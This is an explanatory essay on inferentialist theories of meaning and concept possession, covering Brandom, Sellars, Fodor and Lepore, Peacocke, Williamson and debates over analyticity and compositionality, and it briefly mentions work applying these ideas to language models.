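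McDowell worries that if judgements are constrained only by other judgements, thought is "spinning in the void". Simonelli replies that this confuses the theory of meaning with the theory of knowledge and with metasemantics. The theory of knowledge explains how Ruth is entitled to her claim, which is by seeing the swatch. Metasemantics explains why English speakers have the rules they do for "red", and that explanation will involve light, surfaces and brains. Simonelli thinks that nothing is really red, although our surroundings help to explain why we talk as if some things were.

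This does answer the worry that the world has no influence on what people say. But in a language whose only colour words are "red" and "green", each word excludes the other, both imply "coloured", and both appear in the same rules about seeing. If we swap the two words throughout, every rule still holds, just as every inference stayed good when we shuffled the animals. The rules do not distinguish the meanings of "red" and "green", except that the words exclude each other. English has more connections, since blood is red and grass is green, but then "blood" and "grass" have to get their meanings from somewhere. Simonelli can leave it to metasemantics to explain why "red" applies to red things. A purely inferential theory of "red" is therefore possible, but it leaves much of what people wanted to know to another theory.

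### One cat

In *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024), Ulf Hlobil and Brandom give inferential roles a mathematical form. Brandom explains in *Lecture 3* that Daniel Kaplan adapted the method from the French logician Jean-Yves Girard and that Hlobil developed it further. The theorist starts with an implication frame, a set of sentences and a list of the good implications among them. An implication can have several premises and several conclusions, and it is good if asserting all the premises while denying all the conclusions is out of bounds. An implication with no conclusions is good if its premises are absurd together. An implication with no premises is good if someone discussing the topic is not allowed to deny all its conclusions.

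Let the topic be one particular cat, and let there be only two sentences, q ("It has four legs") and r ("It has lost a leg"). Three implications are good because of what the sentences mean:

- From no premises to q, since cats normally have four legs.
- From no premises to q or r.
- From q and r together to absurdity.

Any implication with the same sentence on both sides is also good, since nobody may assert and deny the same thing. There are four possible sets of premises and four of conclusions, which makes 16 implications:

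| Premises | No conclusion (absurdity) | q | r | q or r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | bad | good | bad | good |
| q | bad | good | bad | good |
| r | bad | bad | good | good |
| q and r | good | good | good | good |

Ten of the implications are good, three from the list and seven because a sentence appears on both sides.

The role of q as a conclusion is the set of contexts in which adding q to the conclusions gives a good implication. The contexts are the same 16 combinations of premises and conclusions. Adding q to the conclusions moves us from the "no conclusion" column to the "q" column, and from the "r" column to the "q or r" column. If q is already a conclusion, adding it changes nothing. The "q" column has one bad entry, in the row where r is the premise. Two contexts lead to it, one with r as the premise and no conclusion, and one with r as the premise and q as the conclusion.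 The "q or r" column has no bad entries, so the role of q as a conclusion contains the other 14 contexts.

To find the role of q as a premise, we move between rows instead. Contexts in the row with no premises move to the "q" row, and contexts in the "r" row move to the "q and r" row. Two contexts lead to each of the two bad entries in the "q" row, so four contexts fail. The "q and r" row has no bad entries, so the other 12 of the 16 contexts are good. The content of "It has four legs" in this frame is the pair of these two roles.

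q fails as a conclusion in two contexts, those where r is the only premise and is not also a conclusion. We may infer from no premises that the cat has four legs, but not once we add the premise that it has lost a leg. In standard logic, adding premises never makes a good inference bad. If we kept that rule here, "It has lost a leg" would also imply "It has four legs", and since the two are absurd together, nobody could coherently say that the cat had lost a leg. We would have to give up either the assumption that a cat has four legs or the observation that some cats do not, though both are sensible.

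The theory needs two roles for each sentence, one as a premise and one as a conclusion, because with only one we would miss either a match or a difference between q and r. As a conclusion, r has 12 good contexts, exactly the same 12 that q has as a premise. So in this small frame, asserting that the cat has four legs has the same inferential role as denying that it has lost one. But q as a conclusion has 14 good contexts, while r as a premise has only 12, so those two roles differ.

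### Saying what follows from what

The frame contains no logical words. Someone who followed it would object if another person said that the cat had four legs and had lost one, but neither could say what was wrong. According to Brandom's logical expressivism, words such as "if" and "not" let people state as claims the inferences and incompatibilities that they previously only respected in practice. He finds the idea in the early Frege, who began his logical notation with a sign for "if". Similarly, Sellars thought that saying one event necessitates another expresses a rule for using the words for those events.

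Under Hlobil and Brandom's rules for logical words, whether an implication containing those words is good depends on which implications without them are good. According to Brandom's *Handout for Lecture 3 Roles and Reasons*, "not" swaps a sentence's roles as premise and conclusion, so "not r" as a premise has the role that r has as a conclusion, and vice versa. A conditional, "if p then q", follows from some premises exactly when q follows from those premises together with p. So "If it has lost a leg, it does not have four legs" follows without any premises exactly when "It does not have four legs" follows from "It has lost a leg". By the rule for "not", it does, because "It has four legs" and "It has lost a leg" are absurd together. The speakers can now use the conditional to say what was wrong.

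Allen (2026), in *Elenchus*, summarises three of Hlobil and Brandom's results. All the inferences of classical logic remain good. The logical words add no new good implications among the old sentences, as Belnap required. They can also express every good implication in the original frame. The first two results are compatible because good inferences cannot always be chained together here, as they can in classical logic. For example, "It has four legs" follows without any premises, and from it we can infer "If it has lost a leg, it has four legs", as in classical logic. But the conditional does not follow without any premises, because "It has lost a leg" does not imply "It has four legs".

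The rule for "not" also has an awkward result. Because "It has four legs" follows without any premises, "It does not have four legs" is absurd on its own, although it is acceptable together with "It has lost a leg". This seems too strict if absurdity means incoherence, since a person who sees a three-legged cat can report that it does not have four legs. The result makes more sense if absurdity means that someone who contradicts a normal expectation should give a reason. In a richer frame, with sentences about what people see, "I have counted its legs" might be reason enough.

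Hlobil and Brandom start from the list of good implications, and a representationalist could draw up the same list from facts about cats. So the mathematics is compatible with either theory of meaning. It also shows that we can describe a sentence's content entirely in terms of what follows from what, even when the inferences have exceptions. Logical words have a practical use whichever theory is right. The word "if" lets a person who dislikes the word "Boche" do more than decline to use it. She can state the inference behind it, "If someone is German, he is cruel", and ask the people who use the word why anyone should believe that.

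## What does it take to have a concept?

A person who refuses to call anyone "Boche" may understand the word as well as the people who use it. She has the concept, meaning she can have thoughts with that content, not just recognise the sound. To explain what this takes, Brandom compares people with things that plainly lack concepts.

### Parrots, thermostats and iron

A trained parrot says "That's red" when it sees something red. A thermostat turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees. A piece of iron rusts in damp surroundings but not in dry ones. Each sorts its surroundings in a thin sense, by responding differently to different conditions. If that were enough for having a concept, iron would have a concept of damp, and nearly everything would have a concept of something.

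Brandom finds it easy but uninformative to say that people are aware of what they sort and iron is not. The parrot presumably sees colours, so sensation cannot distinguish it from a person. Learning cannot either, since the parrot learned its responses. The difference must be that the person understands what she says, but understanding is what we wanted to explain.

Following Sellars, Brandom holds that to have the concept of red is to have practical mastery of the inferences that involve it, so that one can tell what follows from calling something red and what would be a reason for calling it red. The mastery is practical because it does not require stating any rule. A child shows it when she takes back "That's red" after a closer look convinces her that the thing is green.

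If having a concept consists in mastering its connections with other concepts, nobody can have only one. Brandom compares grasping a single concept to "the sound of one hand clapping". It also follows that no community could speak a language made up entirely of observation reports. A report has to be able to serve as a reason for some further claim, so the speakers must reach some of their claims by inference. They could still do without words such as "gene", which people apply only by inference. An empiricist could not then use pure observation reports as a neutral base, because reports with no role in inference would not be claims. This argument does not apply to Neander's frog, whose brain may represent something small, dark and moving without making a claim about it.

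Mastery also comes in degrees. Tellurium is a brittle element that metallurgists add to steel to make it easier to cut. Brandom says a metallurgist understands the concept of tellurium better than he does, because she learned in her training to make inferences that he can only roughly approximate. Fodor and Lepore reply in *Brandom's Burdens* that the metallurgist has the same concept as the rest of us but knows more about tellurium.

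Their description sounds more natural for tellurium, just as we would say that a doctor knows more than her patient about measles. It sounds less natural for a small child who calls every friendly man "uncle" without knowing that uncles are relatives. She seems to grasp the concept only partly, and it would be odd to say that she grasps it fully but is ignorant about uncles. So partial grasp is probably real, but it is hard to separate from ordinary ignorance. Brandom, who follows Quine in refusing to draw a sharp line between meaning and belief, does not expect to find a clear boundary between partial grasp and ignorance.

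### From labels to logic

Brandom (2018) complains in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* that philosophers have not shared what they know about concepts with psychologists and computer scientists. One of the book's lectures, "How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science", distinguishes four grades of concept use, each of which presupposes the ones below it.

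The lowest grade is labelling. Suppose a woman is clearing out someone's attic, and every box has a red, yellow or green sticker. She can sort the boxes perfectly, but she learns only that boxes with the same colour have something in common. Then the owner explains that he put red stickers on boxes to throw away, green ones on boxes to keep and yellow ones on boxes he hasn't decided about. Now the stickers describe the boxes, because for Brandom describing, the second grade, is classification that has consequences. Learning to respond to a more complicated combination of features, such as "red and either round or heavy", yields only a more complicated label.

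The third grade comes with words such as "if". When John says "The traffic light is red", we may conclude that cars ought to stop, and also that John can see the light. The first conclusion follows from what he said, and the second from his saying it, since the light could be red with John nowhere near it. We can separate the two by putting the sentence in a conditional, where nobody asserts it. "If the light is red, cars ought to stop" makes sense, but "If the light is red, John can see it" does not. A creature that understands "if" can consider a claim without making it. When it hears "If the red light is on, there is a biscuit in the drawer", it does not go straight to the drawer, and it does not object when the light is off and the drawer is empty.

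Descartes thought that people first entertain an idea and then accept or reject it. Brandom, following Frege, holds that making claims comes first, and that entertaining a claim means being able to use it in conditionals to explore what would follow if it were true. Putting sentences inside other sentences also brings out differences that do not show when people use them alone. "It is nice here" and "It is nice where I am" do the same job in conversation. But "It is always nice here" means that this place is always nice, while "It is always nice where I am" means that the speaker's surroundings are always nice, wherever the speaker goes.

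The last grade depends on seeing patterns in sentences. "Kant admired Kant" and "Rousseau admired Rousseau" each imply that someone admired himself, but "Kant admired Rousseau" does not. The only word the first two sentences share, "admired", is also in the third, so the inference depends on the pattern they share, in which the same name appears in both places. The concept of a self-admirer is a concept of that pattern, and Frege was the first to give logicians a way to express such concepts. Even simple arithmetic needs them, for instance to state that every number is followed by another.

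Brandom says this order is logical, not psychological. He means that a speaker would not count as using "red" in a conditional unless they could also use it to describe things. Representationalists can accept the order of the upper grades, since a thinker cannot build complicated thoughts without simpler ones. They dispute the step from labels to descriptions, where Brandom holds that inference alone distinguishes the two.

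### Thinking about dogs

In *Having Concepts* (2004), Fodor rejects this approach. He thinks that nearly all the important philosophers of mind in the twentieth century made the same mistake of explaining concept possession by something the thinker knows or knows how to do. On his own view, which he calls Cartesian, a person has the concept DOG if and only if she can think about dogs as such. According to McGinn's *Fodor on Concept Possession*, Fodor requires nothing more, and he later gave the same account of TABLE and PRIME NUMBER.

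The words "as such" matter. If dogs are Granny's favourite animals, someone can think about Granny's favourite animals, and so in a way about dogs, without having the concept DOG. They have the concept if they can think of dogs as dogs. Fodor thinks skill in inference comes after having concepts, because nobody can draw an inference without first understanding its premises and conclusion. In their review of his book on concepts, Stainton and Viger (2000) also quote him as holding that having one concept never requires having any other.

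A person can plausibly have one concept without a particular other. A toddler, for example, may well think about dogs before she has any concept of an animal. It is harder to believe that she could have the concept DOG and no others, since she would presumably have to think something about dogs, such as that one is near. Fodor and Lepore treat thinking about a thing as more basic than thinking that something is true of it. Fodor's example is Proust's character Swann, who cannot stop thinking about Odette, but Swann also thinks many things about her.

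Brandom could accept Fodor's formula that to have DOG is to be able to think about dogs as such, and add that this ability consists in mastering certain inferences. Fodor therefore needs an account of thinking about dogs that doesn't appeal to such mastery. His causal theory is supposed to provide one. It holds that the symbol DOG means dog because its connection with its other causes depends on its connection with dogs. So the formula favors Fodor's view over Brandom's only if that theory succeeds.

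Besides his arguments about which inferences could count and how concepts combine, Fodor argues that his opponents' accounts are circular. Suppose that having DOG requires being able to sort dogs from other things. If dogs bark and nothing else does, a person who has only the concept of a barker can pass this test. We could ask how she would sort a barking animal that was not a dog, but this remedy fails for some pairs of concepts. Every possible triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides, and vice versa, so the two concepts sort all possible cases in the same way. Yet someone could have the concept of a triangle without the concept of a three-sided figure. Fodor concludes that only sorting things *as triangles* shows that a person has TRIANGLE, and nobody can do that unless she already has the concept.

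This is a good argument against identifying concepts with sorting, but Brandom doesn't do that. He could even use the argument, since the two concepts plausibly differ in that a person can infer "has three angles" from "triangle" at once but needs a little geometry to infer "has three sides".

### Inferences that need no further reason

Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) develops this thought about immediate inferences into an account between Brandom's and Fodor's. For each concept, Peacocke tries to state a possession condition, something a thinker must do to have that concept. According to the condition Fodor quotes, a thinker has the concept of conjunction if the steps in Gentzen's rules for "and" are "primitively compelling" to her because of their form. For an observational concept such as red, the condition could combine an inference, such as the one from "red" to "coloured",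 with the ability to pick out red things by looking. A person who cannot tell red from green would then lack the concept, although Fodor allows that there may be no fact of the matter about whether she has it.

Peacocke agrees with Brandom that some inferences are part of having a concept, and he adds that having a concept of something we observe also involves sorting things. He explains possession by what an individual thinker finds compelling, whereas Brandom appeals to what people hold one another to. To avoid circularity, Peacocke does not allow an account of having the concept of conjunction to say that the thinker has beliefs about conjunctions, since she would need the concept to have them.

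Fodor thinks that Peacocke breaks this rule. The phrase "because of their form" must stay in the condition, because otherwise a person could satisfy the condition by accident. Fodor imagines a rare disease, "conjunctivitis", whose victims accept a conjunction exactly when they accept both of its parts. If "form" means logical form, then the thinker has to recognise "and" as a word for conjunction, and so must already have the concept. If it means only the arrangement of the words, then it gives her no reason to think the inference is good, because the inference is good only given what "and" means.

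One can dispute the first half of this. If a person needed to believe that "and" expresses conjunction before she could infer "John swims" from "John swims and Mary swims", she would also need to apply that belief to the sentence, which takes another inference. Lewis Carroll's tortoise raised this problem for Achilles. At some point people must draw a conclusion without a further belief to license it, and Peacocke's word "primitively" allows for this.

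The disease is a harder case, since its victims also draw conclusions without a further belief. An inferentialist might answer that we have tested them on too little. We should also see how they handle "If John and Mary swim, the pool will be full", which one can accept without accepting the conjunction, and whether they can tell someone who denies the conjunction what she has to give up. If they can do all this, it is hard to see what they are missing. Fodor would say that they might still not be thinking conjunctive thoughts. But on his account, conjunctive thoughts are those that are true just when both their parts are true, and his causal theory does not explain how a thought comes to be like that, since "and" does not stand for anything that could cause it.

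### Experts who reject the obvious

If having a concept requires accepting certain inferences, then nobody who rejects them has the concept. Philosophers have looked for people who reject the most basic ones and understand the words perfectly well. The best-known real example is Vann McGee, a logician who in 1985 published apparent counterexamples to modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer q from "if p then q" and p. Just before the American presidential election of 1980, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan far ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had read the polls had good reason to believe two things:

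- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.

Vann McGee argued in 1985 that modus ponens is not valid, using the 1980 US presidential election as an example. Polls before the election showed Ronald Reagan, a Republican, well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with John Anderson, another Republican, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. By modus ponens it follows that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. But they had no reason to believe that, because if Reagan lost, the winner would almost certainly be Carter. Most logicians still think modus ponens is valid. Even if they are right and McGee is mistaken, nobody would say that he does not understand the word "if".

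*Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a handout for a philosophy seminar, summarises how Timothy Williamson uses McGee's case together with two imaginary ones. Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F. He also believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes, so he rejects "Every vixen is a vixen". Stephen rejects it because he thinks that "vixen" is vague, that applying the sentence to a borderline case gives something neither true nor false, and that the whole sentence is therefore neither true nor false. Williamson supposes that both men have published on the logic of "every" and insist that they use it in its ordinary English sense. Having a wrong theory about a word does not in itself make a person use it with a different meaning.

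A defender could say that Peter is at least disposed to accept the sentence and that his theory gets in the way. But nothing anyone says to Peter will change his mind, so he does not seem to have the disposition. It may exist in his unconscious processes, but then the defence depends on a guess about how human brains work, and even a correct guess would not show that any creature that understood "every" must work like that.

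These cases are most damaging to accounts like Peacocke's, which require particular inferences. A weaker account could require only inferences that McGee and Peter still accept. McGee rejects modus ponens only for conditionals that contain further conditionals, and Peter would infer "Rover is a mammal" from "Every dog is a mammal" and "Rover is a dog". But Williamson's method can be applied to almost any required inference, because one can imagine an intelligent person who declines to make it on the basis of a strange theory.

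*Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* points out that Williamson has in mind a strict link, on which understanding always comes with assent to a certain truth, and that philosophers can construe the link in other ways. Wikforss, in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, construes it holistically. She agrees with Williamson that understanding a word does not require accepting any particular sentence, but she notes that he always supplies a story to explain the speaker's odd claim. In one example, someone says that a neighbour's three-year-old is an adult because he thinks polluted water has slowed the child's growth. We consider this person foolish but competent in English. If somebody said the same thing with no explanation, and denied for no reason that vixens are female foxes, we would conclude that she did not know what the words meant.

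Wikforss also uses an example from Tyler Burge, in which a man says sincerely that he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast. We would normally take him to mean orange juice. We might take him at his word if he worked in a zoo, or if a quack had sold him a cure labelled orangutan juice. So what a person says elsewhere determines whether an odd remark expresses an odd belief or has a different meaning. Williamson says that such background agreement only makes communication easier, and he relies instead on the speaker's connection with the wider community's practice. Wikforss replies that this does not explain when members of a community mean the same by their words.

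Brandom can accept all of this, since he requires mastery of some of a concept's inferential connections but names none that everyone must accept. But the result does not favour him over every representationalist. Wikforss treats her links as part of what explains how words get their meanings, and she notes that such an explanation is compatible with the view that meanings are truth conditions. Davidson's theory combines the two in roughly this way.

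Fodor can say that he predicted the cases of McGee, Peter and Stephen, since on his view having a concept never consists in accepting an inference. He has more trouble with a speaker who is wrong about vixens at every point and can't explain why she holds her views. He could reply that she may be thinking about vixens even though we could have no evidence of it, since he separates what someone means from how we find it out.

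"Boche" raises a further problem for Brandom himself. He writes that endorsing the inference from lightning to thunder is part of grasping those concepts, but people grasp "Boche" without endorsing its inference. If knowing what a word's users commit themselves to is enough, then McGee grasps "if", since he knows exactly which inferences other people draw with it. But such knowledge cannot be enough for all of a person's concepts at once. To know what "Boche" commits its users to, she must know what cruelty is, and she must use some concepts in earnest to say what follows from those she only observes others using.

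### Being bound by a concept

The metallurgist, the ignorant layman and the eccentric logician would draw different inferences, but Brandom can say that they have the same concept, because having a concept is a matter of which rules apply to a person. In *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning*, Brandom (2016) says that Descartes asked how well we grasp our ideas, whereas Kant asked how they bind us. Kant thought of concepts as rules that settle what we make ourselves responsible for when we judge. Anyone who says that a lump of metal is tellurium is committed to its melting at about 450 °C, even if they would have guessed 2,000 °C. The metallurgist and the layman are answerable to the same rule, though the metallurgist knows it better.

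If grasping a concept means being answerable to the good inferences that involve it, people can have the concept without knowing all of those inferences. This also answers an objection from Fodor and Lepore. Many good inferences depend on how the world is, and everybody is ignorant about most of the world, so they say only God would have any concepts if grasping one meant mastering all the good inferences that involve it.

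They do not think that talk of norms helps with a related problem. Suppose one person thinks we may infer "animal" from "dog" and another thinks we may not. They argue in a footnote that the two then have different norms, so we have only replaced the question of which inferences matter with the question of which norms matter. This seems too quick, because what a person takes to be correct may not be correct. Two drivers may disagree about whether the law allows them to turn right at a red light, yet the same law binds both. But the drivers can look up a statute, and nobody has written one for "dog". On Brandom's theory each person also keeps score by her own beliefs, so he still has to explain how they can all share a rule that nobody has stated.

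Being bound by rules also cannot be all there is to having a concept. The parrot makes the same sound as a person who says "That's red", but we do not hold it to anything, presumably because this would be pointless when it cannot give a reason if challenged or take the remark back. A speaker therefore needs some practical skill before the rules apply to her, though once they do, they also govern uses beyond her skill. Brandom needs both the skill and the rules. The skill is a matter of degree, and something like Wikforss's test, whether we can make sense of the person's use of the word as a whole, is probably as precise a standard for it as we can get.

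Several authors now apply these ideas to language models. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that when people and models communicate, only the people judge whether an output is correct and are accountable for it, and the output's standing depends on what people do with it. For Fenoglio, undertaking a commitment means having a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction the speaker. Fenoglio holds that no behavioural evidence can show that a system has this position, however capable it is, but leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's notions to measure how far the confidence of a model's claims exceeds the entitlement behind them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes to measure whether a model stands by what its assertions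 commit it to. By that standard, someone who says that Paris is the capital of France may not then deny that Paris is in France.

### Infants and animals

Brandom does not say that animals have no concepts. He says people may call labels a kind of concept, perhaps so as not to be "beastly to the beasts", as long as they do not then credit the animal with everything that comes with describing. He does not think we know which animals can describe. Human children clearly learn to, and he wants psychologists to find out when and how. He also asks whether anyone has tried to teach apes to use conditionals.

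The boundary between labeling and describing is less clear than the parrot example suggests, because Brandom counts actions among the consequences that turn a label into a description. To classify something as dangerous may be to make it appropriate to run away. A monkey that sees a leopard and climbs a tree then seems to have described the leopard, and a thermostat that turns on the furnace seems to have described the cold. Brandom has to say that the creature must treat the action as appropriate, not just perform it. One could look for evidence of this by observing whether the monkey stays on the ground when the leopard is behind a fence, or whether it later ignores a monkey that gave a false alarm, though neither would be conclusive. Brandom grants that animals without language deal skilfully with the things around them, as a predator does when it stalks its prey, and he wants to explain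 how talking could grow out of skills like these.

Peacocke's conditions, at least in the form Fodor quotes, do not mention speech. An ape could have the concept of conjunction if it found the right steps compelling for the right reason, though its reason would be hard to establish.

Fodor's view makes it easiest for infants and animals to have concepts. To have DOG, a creature needs no language, no particular inferences and nobody to correct it. But his view gives little help in deciding which creatures have the concept. Fodor observes that psychologists usually test for a concept by checking whether a creature can tell the things it applies to from other things. By his own argument about barkers, though, an infant who sorts dogs perfectly may be sorting them by their bark. Fodor thinks that people learn many concepts, but his view implies that nobody could learn the concept of conjunction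 by learning the rules for "and", because a child must already have the concept to accept a conjunction for the right reason.

On Brandom's view, a child cannot have just one concept or acquire her concepts one at a time, because each requires others. But grasp comes in degrees, so she can partly grasp several concepts together and improve her grasp of them all. If grasp were all or nothing, it would be mysterious how she could acquire any. A two-year-old who says "dog", expects the thing to bark and objects when her brother calls it a cat has begun to grasp two or three concepts.

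## Which inferences fix a word's meaning, and how do word meanings combine?

A two-year-old who has met only one dog, at her grandmother's house, may expect dogs to bark and also to live at her grandmother's house. An inferentialist wants to say that inferences of the first sort give "dog" its meaning and inferences of the second sort do not. Fodor and Lepore argue that nobody who explains meaning by inference can justify this distinction. They also argue that inferential roles, unlike meanings, do not combine when words are put together into phrases.

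### Cats, mats and thunder

*Brandom's Burdens* argues that the inferences of formal logic can't be the only ones that fix a word's meaning, because they would give "cat" and "mat" the same role. "That's a cat, and it's wet" implies "That's a cat" just as "That's a mat, and it's wet" implies "That's a mat". Most theorists have therefore counted analytic inferences too, such as the one from "cat" to "animal". But an analytic inference is good because of what its words mean, so "cat" would need a meaning before its inferences could give it one.

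The alternative is to count every good inference as fixing meaning, whatever makes it good. Brandom, following Sellars, gives the step from "Lightning is seen now" to "Thunder will be heard soon" as an example of a material inference. Fodor and Lepore answer that thunder follows lightning because of the laws of meteorology, whatever the rules of our language. They find the prospect of an analytic meteorology "more than we can bear". They add that only God would then have any concepts, since no one else knows every good inference. Brandom can answer that good inferences bind even people who do not know them, but this does not explain why meteorology should bear on the meaning of "lightning".

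Brandom accepts Quine's demand that anyone who divides good inferences into those that fix meaning and those that do not should be able to point to a feature of people's use of words that reflects the division. The reason is that we attribute meanings to explain how people use words, much as physicists introduce unobservable particles to explain what they observe. This demand makes the problem harder, because Quine looked for such a feature, for instance in sentences that nobody would ever give up, and found none.

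### Copper

Sellars thought he had found a way to tell which inferences belong to a concept. Suppose all the coins in a woman's pocket happen to be copper. The inference from "This coin is in her pocket" to "This coin is copper" then never leads from truth to falsehood. But if she had put a nickel in her pocket, it would not have turned into copper, whereas if the nickel had been copper, it would have melted at 1,083.4 °C. Sellars counts the inference from copper to its melting point as part of the concept and leaves out the one about the pocket. People do distinguish the two in practice, so this meets Quine's demand. Quine would hardly have accepted it, though, because he distrusted claims about what would have been the case. Brandom (2019), in *Opening and SRLG Recap for Week 5*, says that Sellars's argument from such claims to inferentialism would not have persuaded Quine.

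Few inferences hold no matter what else we suppose. In *Roles and Reasons* (2025), Brandom considers the inference from "The lion is very hungry" to "The lion will chase the gazelle". It would fail if an elephant had squashed the gazelle, but it does not depend on whether today is Tuesday or where a beetle sits on a distant tree. To grasp the concept of a lion, a person needs a rough sense of which changes would affect such inferences. So an inference can have exceptions and still meet Sellars's criterion, but meeting it becomes a matter of degree.

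A drawback of Sellars's view is that people who discover a law change their concepts. Reference works now give copper's melting point as about 1,084.6 °C, a degree or so above the figure Brandom uses. On Sellars's view, the chemists who corrected the figure replaced a slightly incorrect concept of copper with a better one, as well as improving their beliefs about copper. Brandom accepts this consequence. He points out that we call stone floors colder than wooden ones even when their temperatures are the same, and that physicists rightly ignored this usage in developing the concept of temperature. That is a good reason not to treat ordinary talk about meaning as final. But physicists could show what they gained by separating temperature from how cold a floor feels, and it is less clear what we gain by saying that a corrected measurement changes a concept.

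The criterion also fails to exclude meteorology from the meaning of "lightning", since thunder follows lightning by law. And it risks treating too many expressions as synonymous. Whatever follows by law from "This is copper" also follows by law from "This is the element with atomic number 29", yet someone can understand both sentences and wonder whether copper has that number. Sellars could reply that the longer expression has parts, such as "number", whose roles "copper" does not share. He would then need to explain how the roles of parts contribute to the role of the whole.

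### All of them

Brandom regards Sellars's answer as workable, but in *Making It Explicit* he adopts a version of Quine's, that all good inferences count toward meaning. Most of them need several premises. "This is copper" does not imply "This is liquid", but it does when we add "This is at 1,200 °C". What follows from a sentence therefore depends on what else we accept, and Quine concluded that only a whole theory has a meaning of its own. Brandom grants that he is giving up the idea that each sentence has a content of its own, and he replaces it with the inferential connections among sentences.

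This saves Brandom from having to separate the inferences that fix a word's meaning from those that don't, and it partly answers the joke about meteorology. Fodor and Lepore assume that speakers lay down the rules of language, in which case it would be absurd for such a rule to govern thunder. For Brandom, every good inference depends both on what words mean and on how the world is, so people may have to study the weather to find out which inferences "lightning" licenses. But he cannot say, as most of us would, that a person who has never connected thunder with lightning knows what "lightning" means and is only ignorant about storms.

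Fodor and Lepore say that if Brandom rejects the distinction between what language contributes and what the world contributes, he needs to show that he can make sense of content without it. Brandom answers that the best way to show this is to work out a theory of content that doesn't use the distinction. He adds that an inferentialist needs to choose which inferences fix meaning only if it is incoherent to say that they all do. So he thinks the problem of choosing reduces to holism's problem of how people whose beliefs differ can understand one another.

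### Defending the analytic inferences

A third possibility is to defend the analytic/synthetic distinction, which Quine rejected. Boghossian, in *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, discusses Fodor and Lepore's claim that if Quine is right about analyticity, theories of meaning based on conceptual role are false. Even if that is so, a theorist who is confident of such a theory could conclude that Quine was wrong. Boghossian later argued that nobody who rejects the distinction "can plausibly stop short of a radical indeterminacy about meaning" (quoted in McCullagh's *Do inferential roles compose?*, 2003). With the distinction in place, each word would have a short list of inferences that its users could share, and other inferences, such as those meteorologists draw about thunder, would not be part of its meaning.

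The charge of circularity is weaker than it looks, because an inference can help fix a word's meaning without that meaning making the inference good. The inference from "German" to "cruel" helps give "Boche" its meaning, but it is a bad inference. A theorist could therefore pick out the inferences that fix meaning by some other feature, as Peacocke does when he looks for the ones that thinkers find compelling without needing a further reason. It is harder to find inferences that pass such a test. McGee rejects modus ponens and still understands "if", and people may infer "untidy" from "bachelor" as readily as they infer "unmarried". For most words, nobody has a convincing list of the inferences that fix their meaning.

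### Brown cows

Few people have read the sentence "Polly hid two bus tickets inside a trombone", but anyone who knows the words will understand it. Most semanticists explain this with the principle, stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), that the meanings of an expression's parts, and the way they are put together, determine the meaning of the whole. Fodor and Lepore think this principle rules out identifying meanings with inferential roles, and their *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* presents the argument as a dilemma.

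Suppose a farmer thinks that brown cows are dangerous, but does not think this of cows or brown things in general. He infers "Bertha is an animal" from "Bertha is a brown cow", which the role of "cow" explains, and "Bertha is not green", which the role of "brown" explains. He also infers "Bertha is dangerous", which seems to follow from neither word. If all his inferences count toward meaning, the role of "brown cow" contains something that the roles of its parts do not supply. If only the analytic ones count, this problem does not arise, but the inferentialist again has to distinguish analytic inferences from the rest.

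Representationalists have a simple account of the phrase "brown cow". "Brown" applies to one set of things, "cow" to another, and the phrase to whatever is in both. If brown cows are dangerous, that is a fact about the animals, not part of what the words mean.

Fodor went on to defend a general constraint, which Recanati, in *The Fodorian fallacy*, states as "Nothing can be essential to or constitutive of a concept unless it composes." A feature of a concept composes if complex concepts built from that concept have the feature too. Fodor takes the constraint to show that no ability to recognise or infer things can be essential to a concept. Recanati disputes this step. If nobody can have the concept BROWN without being able to recognise brown things, then nobody can have BROWN COW without that ability, since having BROWN COW requires having BROWN. A requirement on the parts can carry over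 to the whole even when the whole has further inferences of its own.

### From sentences to words

Brandom has the additional difficulty of getting from the roles of sentences to the contributions of words, because he starts with sentences, and only sentences can be premises or conclusions. He uses Frege's method of substitution to do this.

Suppose a child has learned to use "Felix is asleep", "Rex is asleep" and "Felix is hungry". She can then replace "Felix" with "Rex" to form "Rex is hungry", which she has never heard. We work out what a word contributes by replacing it with another and seeing how the inferences change. Two words have the same role if replacing one with the other never turns a good inference into a bad one. If the child accepts that Felix is Anna's cat, she is committed to exchanging "Felix" and "Anna's cat" in any sentence about him, including those she has never heard.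 A few such commitments can therefore cover an unlimited number of sentences. According to Brandom, this method has the same formal power as the standard kind of semantics that David Lewis described, which builds the meanings of sentences from those of words.

In a reply to Brandom, Fodor and Lepore point out that the meaning of a sentence does not always determine the meanings of its words, even though the words' meanings determine the sentence's. Let "John" refer to Mary, "Mary" refer to John, and "loves" express the relation of being loved by someone. "John loves Mary" then still says that John loves Mary. This is a small version of the shuffle with Felix, Rex and Polly. Brandom can still explain new sentences, since any way of dividing sentence content among words that gives the right results will do, but he needs something more to say whom "John" refers to.

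Fodor and Lepore also doubt that substitution can sort words into grammatical kinds. If names are the expressions that can replace "John" in "John ate his own lunch", then "Mary" is not a name, because "Mary ate his own lunch" is not good English. Brandom agrees that we must first tidy up English. For example, we cannot put "the first Postmaster General" for "Ben Franklin" in "good old Ben Franklin", but we can if we rewrite the phrase as "Ben Franklin, who is good and old". He says this tidying is not hard. Perhaps so, but whoever does it will probably rely on some idea of which phrases are names.

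### Father at Oxford

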